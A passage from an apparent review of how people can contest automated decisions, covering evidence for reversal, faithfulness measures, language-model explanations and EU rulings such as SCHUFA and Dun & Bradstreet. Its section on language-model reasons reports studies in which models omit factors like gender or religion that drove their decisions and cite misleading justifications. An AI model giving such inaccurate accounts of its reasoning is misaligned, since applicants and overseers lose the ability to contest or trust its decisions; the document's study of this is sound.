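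People also believe that certain facts are reason enough for a decision. Such a belief can conflict with the results of Anchors, an explanation method that finds conditions sufficient to fix the model's decision for nearly all similar files. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a simple model on data about 1,000 German borrowers. According to one Anchor, the model nearly always refuses loans longer than 31.5 months to people with certain kinds of checking account. Suppose an applicant believes that a certain level of savings is reason enough to approve loans of that length. Ten people in the training data met both her condition and the Anchor's, so if she is right, the model is wrong about people like them.

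In the toy version of this conflict, the person concerned does not satisfy the belief's conditions herself. If she did, and the belief were correct, she would have grounds for reversal, but she could have worked this out from the refusal alone, without the Anchor.

The applicant who should have asked for a larger loan comes from the same data. The model refused her a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. It was a poor model, because it was right on 68% of the test data, whereas approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. A reviewer who knew this would have reason to distrust all of the model's decisions, but because of its track record rather than the explanation of her refusal.

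Intuitions can also be mistaken. For example, very high incomes sometimes go with volatile self-employment, so a model may be right to lower its estimate for applicants who have them. In that case, the applicant can learn nothing about her own refusal from the conflict between explanation and intuition.

### Evidence that warrants reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, lead it to reverse a decision: incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity and neglected overruling evidence.

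An incorrect feature value is the simplest case. Once the invented applicant proves that she earns 36,000, the lender has to run the model again with the correct figure, because approval at 34,000 doesn't guarantee approval at 36,000 if the model's estimates can fall as income rises. The argument for reversal assumes that the model's result for her corrected file is right, but a lender could deny this only by casting doubt on its own model.

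Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give the same person different decisions. It arises because developers have to make choices that the data do not settle, including arbitrary ones such as the random seed used in training. Suppose that the file was right after all and the applicant earns 30,000. The lender trains ten equally accurate models by the same process it used for its own model, and six of them approve her.

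Four of the ten models are wrong about her if approval is the epistemically correct decision, and six are wrong if refusal is correct. The lender's process therefore has an estimated chance of at least 0.4 of producing a model that gives her the wrong decision. In general, the lower bound is the share of models that approve the applicant or the share that refuse, whichever is smaller. The proof assumes that her file is accurate, and ten models give only a rough estimate.

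The figure of 0.4 describes the process of choosing a model, not the probability that this refusal was wrong. It would be the same if the lender had happened to choose a model that approved her. The disagreement still weakens the lender's defence, because the lender must justify subjecting her to a model that refuses her when six equally good ones would approve her. The lender can do so if it has a good reason to consider its own model better. The theorem also does not settle whether a six-to-four split should reverse the decision or only send it to a human reviewer.

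Overruling evidence is information that the model did not consider and that would change the epistemically correct decision. For example, the applicant might have a signed contract for a better-paid job, but the model has no field for future income. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence available. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap discussed this principle in 1947. They also present a theorem that considering additional features does not, on average, lead an ideal decision maker to make more normatively wrong decisions.

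This theorem holds for a threshold of 0.5 but can fail for a threshold of 0.80. Suppose 100 applicants look identical to the lender, and each has a 0.84 probability of repaying. The lender approves them all, and 16 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 people with a probability of 0.78 and 50 with a probability of 0.90. The lender now refuses the 50 weaker applicants, 39 of whom would have repaid, and approves the others, 5 of whom default. Wrong decisions rise from 16 to 44.

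The theorem holds if each default counts as four wrongful refusals, as the threshold of 0.80 implies. The weighted total then falls from 64 to 59. More evidence therefore helps the lender achieve its aims, but it can also lead the lender to refuse more people who would have repaid.

An applicant who brings evidence in her own favour, such as a job contract, also faces a practical obstacle. The lender has no model that takes the contract into account, so she has to argue that it raises her probability of repaying enough to change the decision, and the two sides end up negotiating.

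Providing all this evidence would be expensive. The lender would have to train several models, show people their data, answer queries and read what applicants submit. Doing so might also expose proprietary information. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest could become meaningless without such evidence, and they question whether an organisation that cannot provide it should automate the decision at all.

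### Forbidden inputs

Huang and Grote examine the kinds of failure that might lie behind a decision and find that a counterfactual can be powerful evidence of discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, he does not have to show that the model misjudged his abilities, because the employer should not have let his race affect the result. This is compatible with the theorems of Freiesleben and colleagues, who set discrimination aside and analyse only prediction errors.

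The law school model that Wachter and colleagues built depended on race in this way. For Black students with below-average predicted grades, the search produced counterfactuals in which they had a higher test score and were white. Such a result is evidence that race affected the prediction. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race had no effect, because it describes only some of the inputs on which the result depends.

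The number of tests needed for a thorough discrimination check grows quickly with the number of forbidden features. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected an applicant if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have accepted a white man. The organisation therefore has to test combinations of features. If each of $n$ forbidden features has one alternative value, there are $2^n-1$ combinations to test, or 1,023 for ten features.

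A counterfactual about one person also does not prove that a model disadvantages a group, because that requires statistics on many people. A model can still discriminate against an individual when its results are similar across groups. To show discrimination, Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected after personality tests, would have needed to know that a better score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to establish that his bipolar disorder lowered his score and was irrelevant to the job.

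Counterfactuals are less useful to someone like Yaojun, the vegan whose blood disorder makes him an exception to a sound pattern. If the model is right in 95% of cases, he has to argue that he belongs to the other 5%. To choose a counterfactual that helps him show this, the hospital would need to know where its model is weak. Huang and Grote remark that if the hospital knew that, it would probably have tried to fix the weakness.

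### A limited number of questions

The limited queries that Huang and Grote propose would avoid some of these problems, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar. In the invented loan case, a sensible first query would be the applicant's entire file as she believes it to be. If the same model approves that version, at least one entry in the lender's file must differ from what she believes, and she learns this without having to guess which one. She could then use a payslip to prove the error.

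Using the remaining queries well is harder. Huang and Grote suggest testing the most plausible suspicions first, or spreading the queries across different kinds of information, such as demographic and financial. They would let a person rely on any counterfactual that shows the decision depended on a forbidden input, even one that a search for the smallest change would miss. Their reason is that the size of a change depends on a debatable measure of distance.

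The advisers Huang and Grote propose could also use such queries. The social counsellors studied in *Humans in the contestability loop* gave priority to information about procedures and to interactive tools for exploring a model's predictions.

The queries also have to go to the model that made the decision. Lenders update their models, so an organisation must either compute counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model it used, as Wachter and colleagues note. An applicant's ability to contest a decision therefore depends on the lender's records. Someone also has to run the query system, and Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and mediate when the lender has an interest in hiding its mistakes.

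### Challenging the standard itself

All of these definitions measure a decision against the lender's own standards. Suppose a lender requires a repayment probability of at least 0.80 and an applicant's true probability is 0.79. Refusing her is epistemically correct, although 79 out of 100 people like her would repay. She might object that the threshold is too strict, and an applicant to Earnest might object that a lender should not use the default rate at her college, however well it predicts repayment. Neither objection identifies an epistemic error. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that a decision can be epistemically correct and still unjust, for instance because the data reflect past discrimination, but they leave such cases to research on fairness.

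This is a serious omission if accountability includes justifying a decision to the person it affects. According to *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, organisations cannot expect people to abide by an algorithm's outputs if those people might reasonably reject its epistemic and normative standards. Kolarova and Schmude (*Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, 2025) and Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, 2026) also want organisations to justify decisions to the people who receive them.

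*Transparency as design publicity* argues that some wrong predictions are justifiable because the information needed to avoid them does not exist, costs too much or would be immoral to collect. This may excuse a lender for making a mistake, but not for refusing to correct it once the applicant has proved it. The paper also argues that organisations should declare the standards they have chosen, so that the public can debate and revise them.

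In *A Framework to Contest and Justify Algorithmic Decisions* (2021), Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer bring norms into the formal analysis. As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, a person can contest a decision by appealing to norms and justifications, and an interactive tool called Algocate generates evidence for and against the decision. For example, a loan applicant might invoke a norm against judging borrowers by their college. The lender would then need to justify using the college variable, as well as provide evidence that it predicts repayment.

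Freiesleben and colleagues find the idea sound but difficult to implement, because someone has to specify all the relevant norms in formal logic and rank the strength of the arguments. This is easy for a rule that nobody under 18 may borrow, but much harder when the question is whether an applicant's claim not to be judged by her college outweighs a lender's interest in better predictions. Aler Tubella and colleagues (2020) also propose a rule-based approach to contesting the decisions of opaque systems, combined with established software engineering methods.

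Whoever writes and ranks the norms determines which challenges can succeed. If the lender does this, an applicant who rejects its ranking can't win a challenge within the system and has to take her objection to a court, a regulator or a legislature.

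## Computer tests: whether explanations match the model and help the person

The formal results hold only for faithful explanations, those that accurately represent what the model did with a given file. Researchers can test for faithfulness without involving applicants by altering a file, running the model again and comparing the result with the explanation. They can check in a similar way whether a person who acted on the explanation would get a different decision.

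### Three measures of faithfulness

If a lender refuses our applicant mainly because its model counted her college's default rate against her, but the notice cites her income, she may send the lender her payslips. The lender will confirm that it had the right income figure, which hardly affected the decision, and uphold the refusal without anyone checking the default rate. If she had been given no explanation, she might have asked to see her whole file instead.

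*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares three ways of measuring faithfulness. In each, $x$ is the applicant's file and $s(x)$ is the model's score for the decision it made. Here that decision is refusal, so a higher score means stronger support for refusal.

*Infidelity* tests feature attributions. Suppose an attribution implies that resetting the applicant's income to a baseline value would lower the score by 3. Testers make many such changes and average the squared difference between the effect the attribution predicts and the effect they observe:

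$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution values, $I$ is the change to the file, and $\phi^{\top}I$ is the predicted effect. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation.

*Sufficiency* tests a short list of reasons, $R$, such as a credit notice contains. Testers keep only the entries on the list, which leaves a reduced file $x^{R}$. If those entries were enough to support the refusal, the score hardly falls, so lower values are better:

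$$\mathrm{SUFF}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

*Comprehensiveness* tests the same list by removing its entries and keeping everything else, which leaves $x^{\setminus R}$. If the refusal depended on the listed entries, the score falls a long way, so higher values are better:

$$\mathrm{COMP}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. In their example, a file has four entries and a score of 20. Resetting one entry at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations of this result compare as follows:

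| Explanation | Entries it ranks highest | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A gives exactly the four effects that testers observe, so its infidelity is zero. But because the entries interact, the score drops to 1 when only entries 1 and 2 are left in the file, and A does worst on the other two measures, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. B does better than C on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness. A lender that wants to call its explanations faithful could therefore choose whichever measure gives them the best result.

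The researchers say the disagreement arises because the concept is not fully defined. The explanation "your income and savings" could mean that the refusal depended on these two entries, or that these two entries alone would have led to it. Each reading needs a different test, and the right one depends on what the explanation is for.

### Choosing the reasons in a credit notice

To show what such a choice involves, Shanklin and colleagues examine a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for selecting the principal reasons in adverse action notices. The bank later applied for a patent. The method works in four steps:

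1. Group related entries into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history.
2. Choose the profile of an approved applicant as a reference.
3. Starting from the reference, switch the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values, and record how much each switch raises the predicted risk of default. Repeat this for every possible order of switching and average the results for each factor.
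4. Name the factors with the largest averages.

The choice of reference affects which reasons rank highest. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every predictor. An applicant whose notice is based on that profile learns how she differs from a strong borrower, but she needs to know how she differs from someone who only just qualified. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, which the method allows.

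A harder problem is that averaging over all orders can give a low rank to a factor whose correction would reduce the risk most. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points of risk but add nothing separately. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. Whichever of the two interacting factors comes later in the order receives all 4 points, so each averages 2. A notice with room for two reasons will name late payments and recent applications, even though correcting either interacting factor would remove 4 points, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

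The method could instead rank each factor by the effect of correcting it alone, but this fails in a different case. A penalty might apply when *either* of two facts is unfavourable. If both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that covers both cases, but their analysis shows that a bank can follow a mathematically principled method, name factors that raised the score, and still direct an applicant away from the error in her file.

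### Disagreement and conflicting interests

When engineers debug their own model, everyone involved wants the most revealing explanation. When a lender refuses an applicant, their interests conflict, because the applicant wants grounds for a challenge and the lender would rather avoid one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations computed after the decision cannot fulfil their legal purpose in such a conflict. Different methods give different explanations of the same decision, no fact about the model determines which is right, and the lender chooses which method to use.

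Of four attribution methods run on a single prediction about one person, one gave great weight to the first of the 12 inputs, while another gave the most to the ninth. In a standard dataset on German borrowers, which has 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals. For a typical borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another model that had made the same decision.

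Explanations can also be made to mislead deliberately, but the argument does not depend on bad faith. It only requires that a lender prefer, among many defensible explanations, the ones that are hardest to contest. A single applicant cannot detect this preference, because each explanation she might have received would be true in its own terms.

More recent evidence from credit scoring suggests that the disagreement can be milder. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs across a set of loans, but they ranked inputs differently. Home ownership came first under LIME and eleventh under SHAP. These rankings are for the model as a whole, not for one refusal, but order matters a great deal when a notice has room for only a few reasons.

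Bordt and colleagues treat the ambiguity as unavoidable. Shanklin and colleagues partly answer this, since the purpose of a credit notice favours some choices, such as a reference near the threshold. A regulator could reduce the lender's discretion by fixing the method and the reference in advance, but the lender would still choose the model, on which every explanation depends. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing explanations is worth an outside examiner's time. An examiner who can run the model would usually learn more by testing its decisions directly.

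### Reasons written by language models

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can screen a job application and write the reasons for its choice. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways such reasons can be unfaithful. An *incomplete* explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an *unsound* one cites a factor that did not.

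An earlier experiment on GPT-3.5, now an old model, illustrates how explanations can be incomplete. The model chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the experimenters swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills and age but never gender.

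Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched systematically for such omissions in seven models from 2025. The models decided whom to interview, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. For each factor, the researchers created two versions of every application that were meant to differ only in that factor, and compared the decisions. They counted a factor as hidden if its effect on decisions was statistically significant and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions.

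Hidden factors shifted acceptance rates by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points. All the hidden gender effects favoured women, and the hidden ethnic effects favoured minority applicants. Two models also approved more loans for people who wrote formally. In one test, two loan applications differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It justified both decisions by the same debt-to-income ratio, treating it as outweighed by other strengths in the approval and as an insurmountable concern in the rejection. An applicant given that reason for rejection would have disputed her debts rather than the effect of the sentence about religion.

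The researchers caution that a hidden factor is not necessarily improper, and that the altered applications sometimes differ in more ways than intended. Demographic factors appeared far more often in Grok 4.1 Fast's output than in that of the other models. This made its decisions easier to audit but not necessarily less biased.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY had eight models match 100 invented clients to financial advisers and name the three client details that had influenced each choice most. They then changed each detail in turn and counted how often the choice changed. In 57.6% of responses, at least one detail the model had not named mattered more than one it had named. The figure was 58.1% when the researchers instead kept one detail and masked the rest. These omissions were more frequent in newer models. More reasoning reduced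 omissions on the second test. With GPT-5.4, they fell from 76% of responses without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting.

Some evidence also supports the models' explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, including patients who might have heart disease and employees who might quit. Five language models, some of them among the 18, acted as observers. Reading the explanation closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the observers' accuracy without it and perfect prediction. A model's own explanation also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. In 5% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

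These findings are compatible because an explanation that mentions income and debt can help predict most loan decisions while leaving out a factor that changes three in a hundred of them. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough picture of the model. It is much less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because the missing factor is the one she needs to know about.

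Older and smaller models do worse on financial data. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) asked four of them whether each input raised or lowered a prediction, and compared the answers with SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. The questions were about each input's general effect rather than its effect on a single decision, and SHAP is a disputed measure.

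Asking for an explanation can also affect the decision. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés, reports that asking for one may amplify bias. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can also give different answers and reasons when run again on the same file. An organisation that wants to trace a decision must keep the original output, since it cannot count on reproducing it.

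Luo and colleagues propose changing the decision to fit the explanation. A second model deletes from the file every fact that the explanation did not mention, and the first model then decides again. In the nursing example, the first model would have to choose without knowing anyone's gender. In a test with planted hints, this made the factors that influenced answers match those mentioned in the explanations much more closely. The method relies on the second model to find every unmentioned fact, and the deletions could also remove information that would have helped the applicant.

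### A true reason and a second refusal

A faithful explanation is not necessarily useful. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States had more than $100,000 in assets and also owned a suitable home. Under federal rules, either fact bars admission. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google, explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation, but not the home. If the family reduced its assets below the limit and reapplied, the housing authority would refuse it again because of the home.

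*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 141,750 explanations by 20 language models. The models explained decisions made by seven rule systems, four for access to computer systems and three for US benefits (food assistance, student aid and public housing). Each model usually received the rules, the request and the refusal, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, without changing what the person asked for. Let $D$ be the decision rule, $x$ the facts of the case, and $\Delta$ the cited facts that the person may change. Then

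$$\mathrm{RV}=1 \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ with } y_f=x_f \text{ for all } f\notin\Delta \text{ and } D(y)=\text{approve}$$

This holds exactly when $\Delta$ includes at least one fact from every independent reason for the refusal. The family was refused for two such reasons, its assets and its home, which share no facts, so an explanation that cites only one fails. In six of the seven systems, for at least 95% of refusals with several reasons, no single correct reason would have been enough.

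Stronger models did much better. In refusals with several possible reasons, the 11 small open models gave recourse-valid explanations between 23% and 70% of the time, and four larger open models between 44% and 97%. Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI reached 92% to 99%. But every group did worse as the independent reasons multiplied:

| Independent reasons | Small open models | Small open models, asked for every reason | Four open models with extended reasoning | Anthropic and OpenAI models |
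|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions to ask for every reason raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had been below 90%, and by at most 5 points for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. The explanations became longer, and those from most small models included more facts unrelated to the refusal. Length is a drawback in a letter to an applicant. Official guidance to US creditors advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, but a notice that follows this advice may omit a fifth reason that will get the applicant refused again.

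When a refusal had several reasons, checking only whether the stated reasons were correct did no better than chance at separating explanations that gave recourse from those that did not. A strong language model could tell them apart when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. It is safer for an organisation to compute the reasons from the rules and have a language model put the complete list into words.

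Even these figures are optimistic, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if some change to the cited facts would reverse the refusal, even if the explanation doesn't tell the person which change to make. When 13 models addressed the applicant directly, the changes they suggested would have reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases. Some people have no recourse, for instance because of their immigration status. Arunkumar V did not measure whether the models told these applicants that no change they could make would help.

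An incomplete list also weakens a challenge to the original decision. If the family proves that the authority overvalued its assets, a reviewer can accept the proof and still uphold the refusal because of the home.

### Models that explain themselves

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid much of this by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. She recommends models simple enough for people to follow, such as scorecards or short lists of rules.

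Rudin thinks the usual objection to simple models, that they predict less well, is largely a myth for data that come as a table of meaningful entries, as loan files do. Her best-known example is a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used by US courts. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of interpretable model with seven common machine learning models on 20 sets of tabular data, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The interpretable models add up a separate contribution from each input, and a person can read each contribution off a graph.

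That is good evidence against assuming that simple models are less accurate, but it does not rule out a loss of accuracy on a particular lender's data or cover decisions based on free text or images. A lender can find out by building both a simple model and an opaque one and comparing their accuracy. If the simple one does as well, it is hard to see how the lender could justify the opaque one to a refused applicant.

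Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by reasoning from the conflict of interest. They write that anyone unwilling to leave discretion to the organisation that deploys an opaque model has to forbid such models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. A simple model would also show Earnest's college variable to anyone who read it.

Using a simple model would not ensure that applicants hear the right reasons. Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard, but the company's staff still chose reasons from a menu. The public housing rules are published in full, but explanations of them still failed. Someone still has to check the notices, though a simple model lets a regulator compare every notice with the rule that produced the decision.

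### Readers and reviewers

None of these tests involved an applicant. The observers in Mayne and colleagues' experiment were language models, which processed every explanation in full and had no stake in the outcome. A person who has just lost a chance at housing may read the same explanation very differently.

Arunkumar V also had six language models play applicants who had to decide which facts to change. Their choices addressed every reason in 1% to 4% of trials when the explanation gave one correct reason, and in 11% to 96%, depending on the model, when it gave them all. The paper states that this is not evidence of how people read or act on explanations. The results still give cause for caution, because some models often failed to address every reason even when given the complete list.

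The cases are artificial too. Arunkumar V gave every possible combination of facts the same weight, so the results do not show how many real families have two grounds for refusal. Testers can reverse a decision by running the model again, whereas an applicant has to notice a problem, decide that a complaint is worth the trouble and persuade a reviewer. A computer test can show that an explanation would be enough for someone who did all this, but not how many people would do it.

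## Statutes and court rulings: who is owed an explanation

Lenders have little reason to volunteer an explanation that might help applicants dispute a decision, so applicants need a law that requires one. European Union law lets them ask how an automated decision about them was made and, in many cases, have a person review it. US credit law requires creditors to give everyone they refuse the principal reasons, or to tell them that they can ask for those reasons, but it gives them no right to a review.

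### An old dispute about the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access to personal data, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing.

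Recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, lists a right to an explanation of the decision among the safeguards people should have, but neither provision contains the word "explanation". Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but do not create duties of their own.

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter and two colleagues replied in 2017 that it would not. They pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 use the same words as Article 15(1)(h) but apply when an organisation obtains someone's data, usually before there is any decision to explain. They concluded that organisations owed people only a general description of how a system works. *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, which also discussed the question in 2017, cited both papers. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, still describes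 the right as controversial.

On the narrow reading, a lender could tell our applicant that its model considers income, debts and college default rates, which is true of everyone who applies. Some national courts came close to this reading. Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to each factor across all cases, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Courts also held that people are not entitled to enough information to recalculate their own scores.

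### When a score counts as a decision

The first major ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, concerned a woman identified as OQ in court papers. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights because it considered them trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

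If SCHUFA was right, nobody could give OQ the information in Article 15(1)(h), because SCHUFA had made no decision and a lender that buys a score generally doesn't know how the seller calculated it. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-634/21.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case, the Court went through three conditions for Article 22 to apply:

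1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring was a form of automated profiling.
3. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

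A credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection between the company that produces the score and the lender that uses it.

The ruling places the duty to inform on the company that knows how the score works. It also affects whether the company may produce such scores. The Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so SCHUFA needed to qualify for an exception. German law regulated the use of scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether this was enough to authorise producing them. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to that court to decide the point.

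Under the "draws strongly" wording, two applicants with the same score from the same agency may have different rights, because one lender follows the score almost automatically and the other has staff who weigh it against other evidence. Applicants usually cannot tell which kind of lender they are dealing with. Lenders also have an incentive to say that their staff weigh the evidence, and someone would have to examine a lender's records to find out whether its staff ever disagree with the score.

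### A right to explanation after all

In the second case, C-203/22, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached that result, it sent her information that suggested the opposite, including a score showing very good credit standing. It said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight.

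An Austrian federal court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had infringed Article 15(1)(h), or at the very least had not adequately justified withholding the information. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, found that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who thought she should receive:

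- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

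The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. It reasoned mainly from the purpose of the information, which is to let a person state her view and contest the decision, and held that she cannot make full use of those rights without understanding the reasons. The Court thus adopted, without asking for evidence, the first premise of the philosophical case for explanation, that people can challenge only what they understand.

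An organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. It cannot use the system's complexity as an excuse. It also cannot simply send her a formula or describe every step of the calculation, since neither would be concise and intelligible. The expert's list would therefore not have been enough on its own, even though it would have let CK check far more than a summary could.

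The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the weakness shown in the formal analysis, which is that a counterfactual can be true without mentioning the incorrect entry. But the Court also pointed out that people have a separate right to access their data so that they can check its accuracy. The rights to explanation and access work best together. An applicant whose file understates her income would find the mistake in her copy of the data, and a good explanation would tell her whether income affected the refusal.

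The words "actually applied" also make faithfulness a legal requirement, so a European lender would breach it by replacing the real reason with the nearest one on a menu, as Earnest's staff did. It is less clear how the applicant would find out. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, but the Court's answer contains no such requirement. The Court did say that the agency had to explain any difference between the profile that led to CK's refusal and the one it reported to her. CK could suspect a difference because the agency had praised her credit standing, yet the phone operator had refused her a €10 contract. Someone who receives a false explanation that fits the refusal has no such clue, and would depend on a supervisory authority using its power to demand information from the organisation.

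The Court held that an organisation that considers some of the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. Secrecy is therefore a weaker defence than it was for SCHUFA, but the applicant may still have to trust an official's assessment of evidence she has not seen.

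After this ruling, a general list of weights is hard to defend as a complete answer, because the right also covers the result in the individual case. But the ruling came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and it concerned only what the agency had to tell her. The phone operator was not a party, and nobody in the proceedings asked a court to make the operator reconsider the contract.

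### Two newer rights

The EU has since added explanation rights in Article 18(8) of its Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) and Article 86 of its AI Act. Górski quotes Article 86 in full, and SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog article on explanations of refusals, sets out the rights in Article 18(8).

| Provision | Trigger | Content owed | Who owes it | What the person can do next |
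|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data | The organisation that makes the automated decision, which may be a scoring agency | Obtain human intervention, state her view, contest the decision |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision | The creditor | Obtain human intervention, state her view, request a review of the assessment and the decision |
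| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | The role of the system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | The deployer | Article 86 itself provides no review; she can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 |

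The directive is the most useful of the three to a refused borrower. It applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid the duty to explain by having an employee approve the computer's recommendation. The borrower can also demand a review of the decision. However, the duty falls on the lender, and the CJEU observed in the SCHUFA case that a company that buys a score generally cannot explain it. Unless the lender obtains the necessary information from the agency by contract, the borrower may get a clear explanation of how the lender used her score but not of how the agency calculated it. She could then ask the agency for an explanation under the GDPR, if the lender drew strongly enough on the score.

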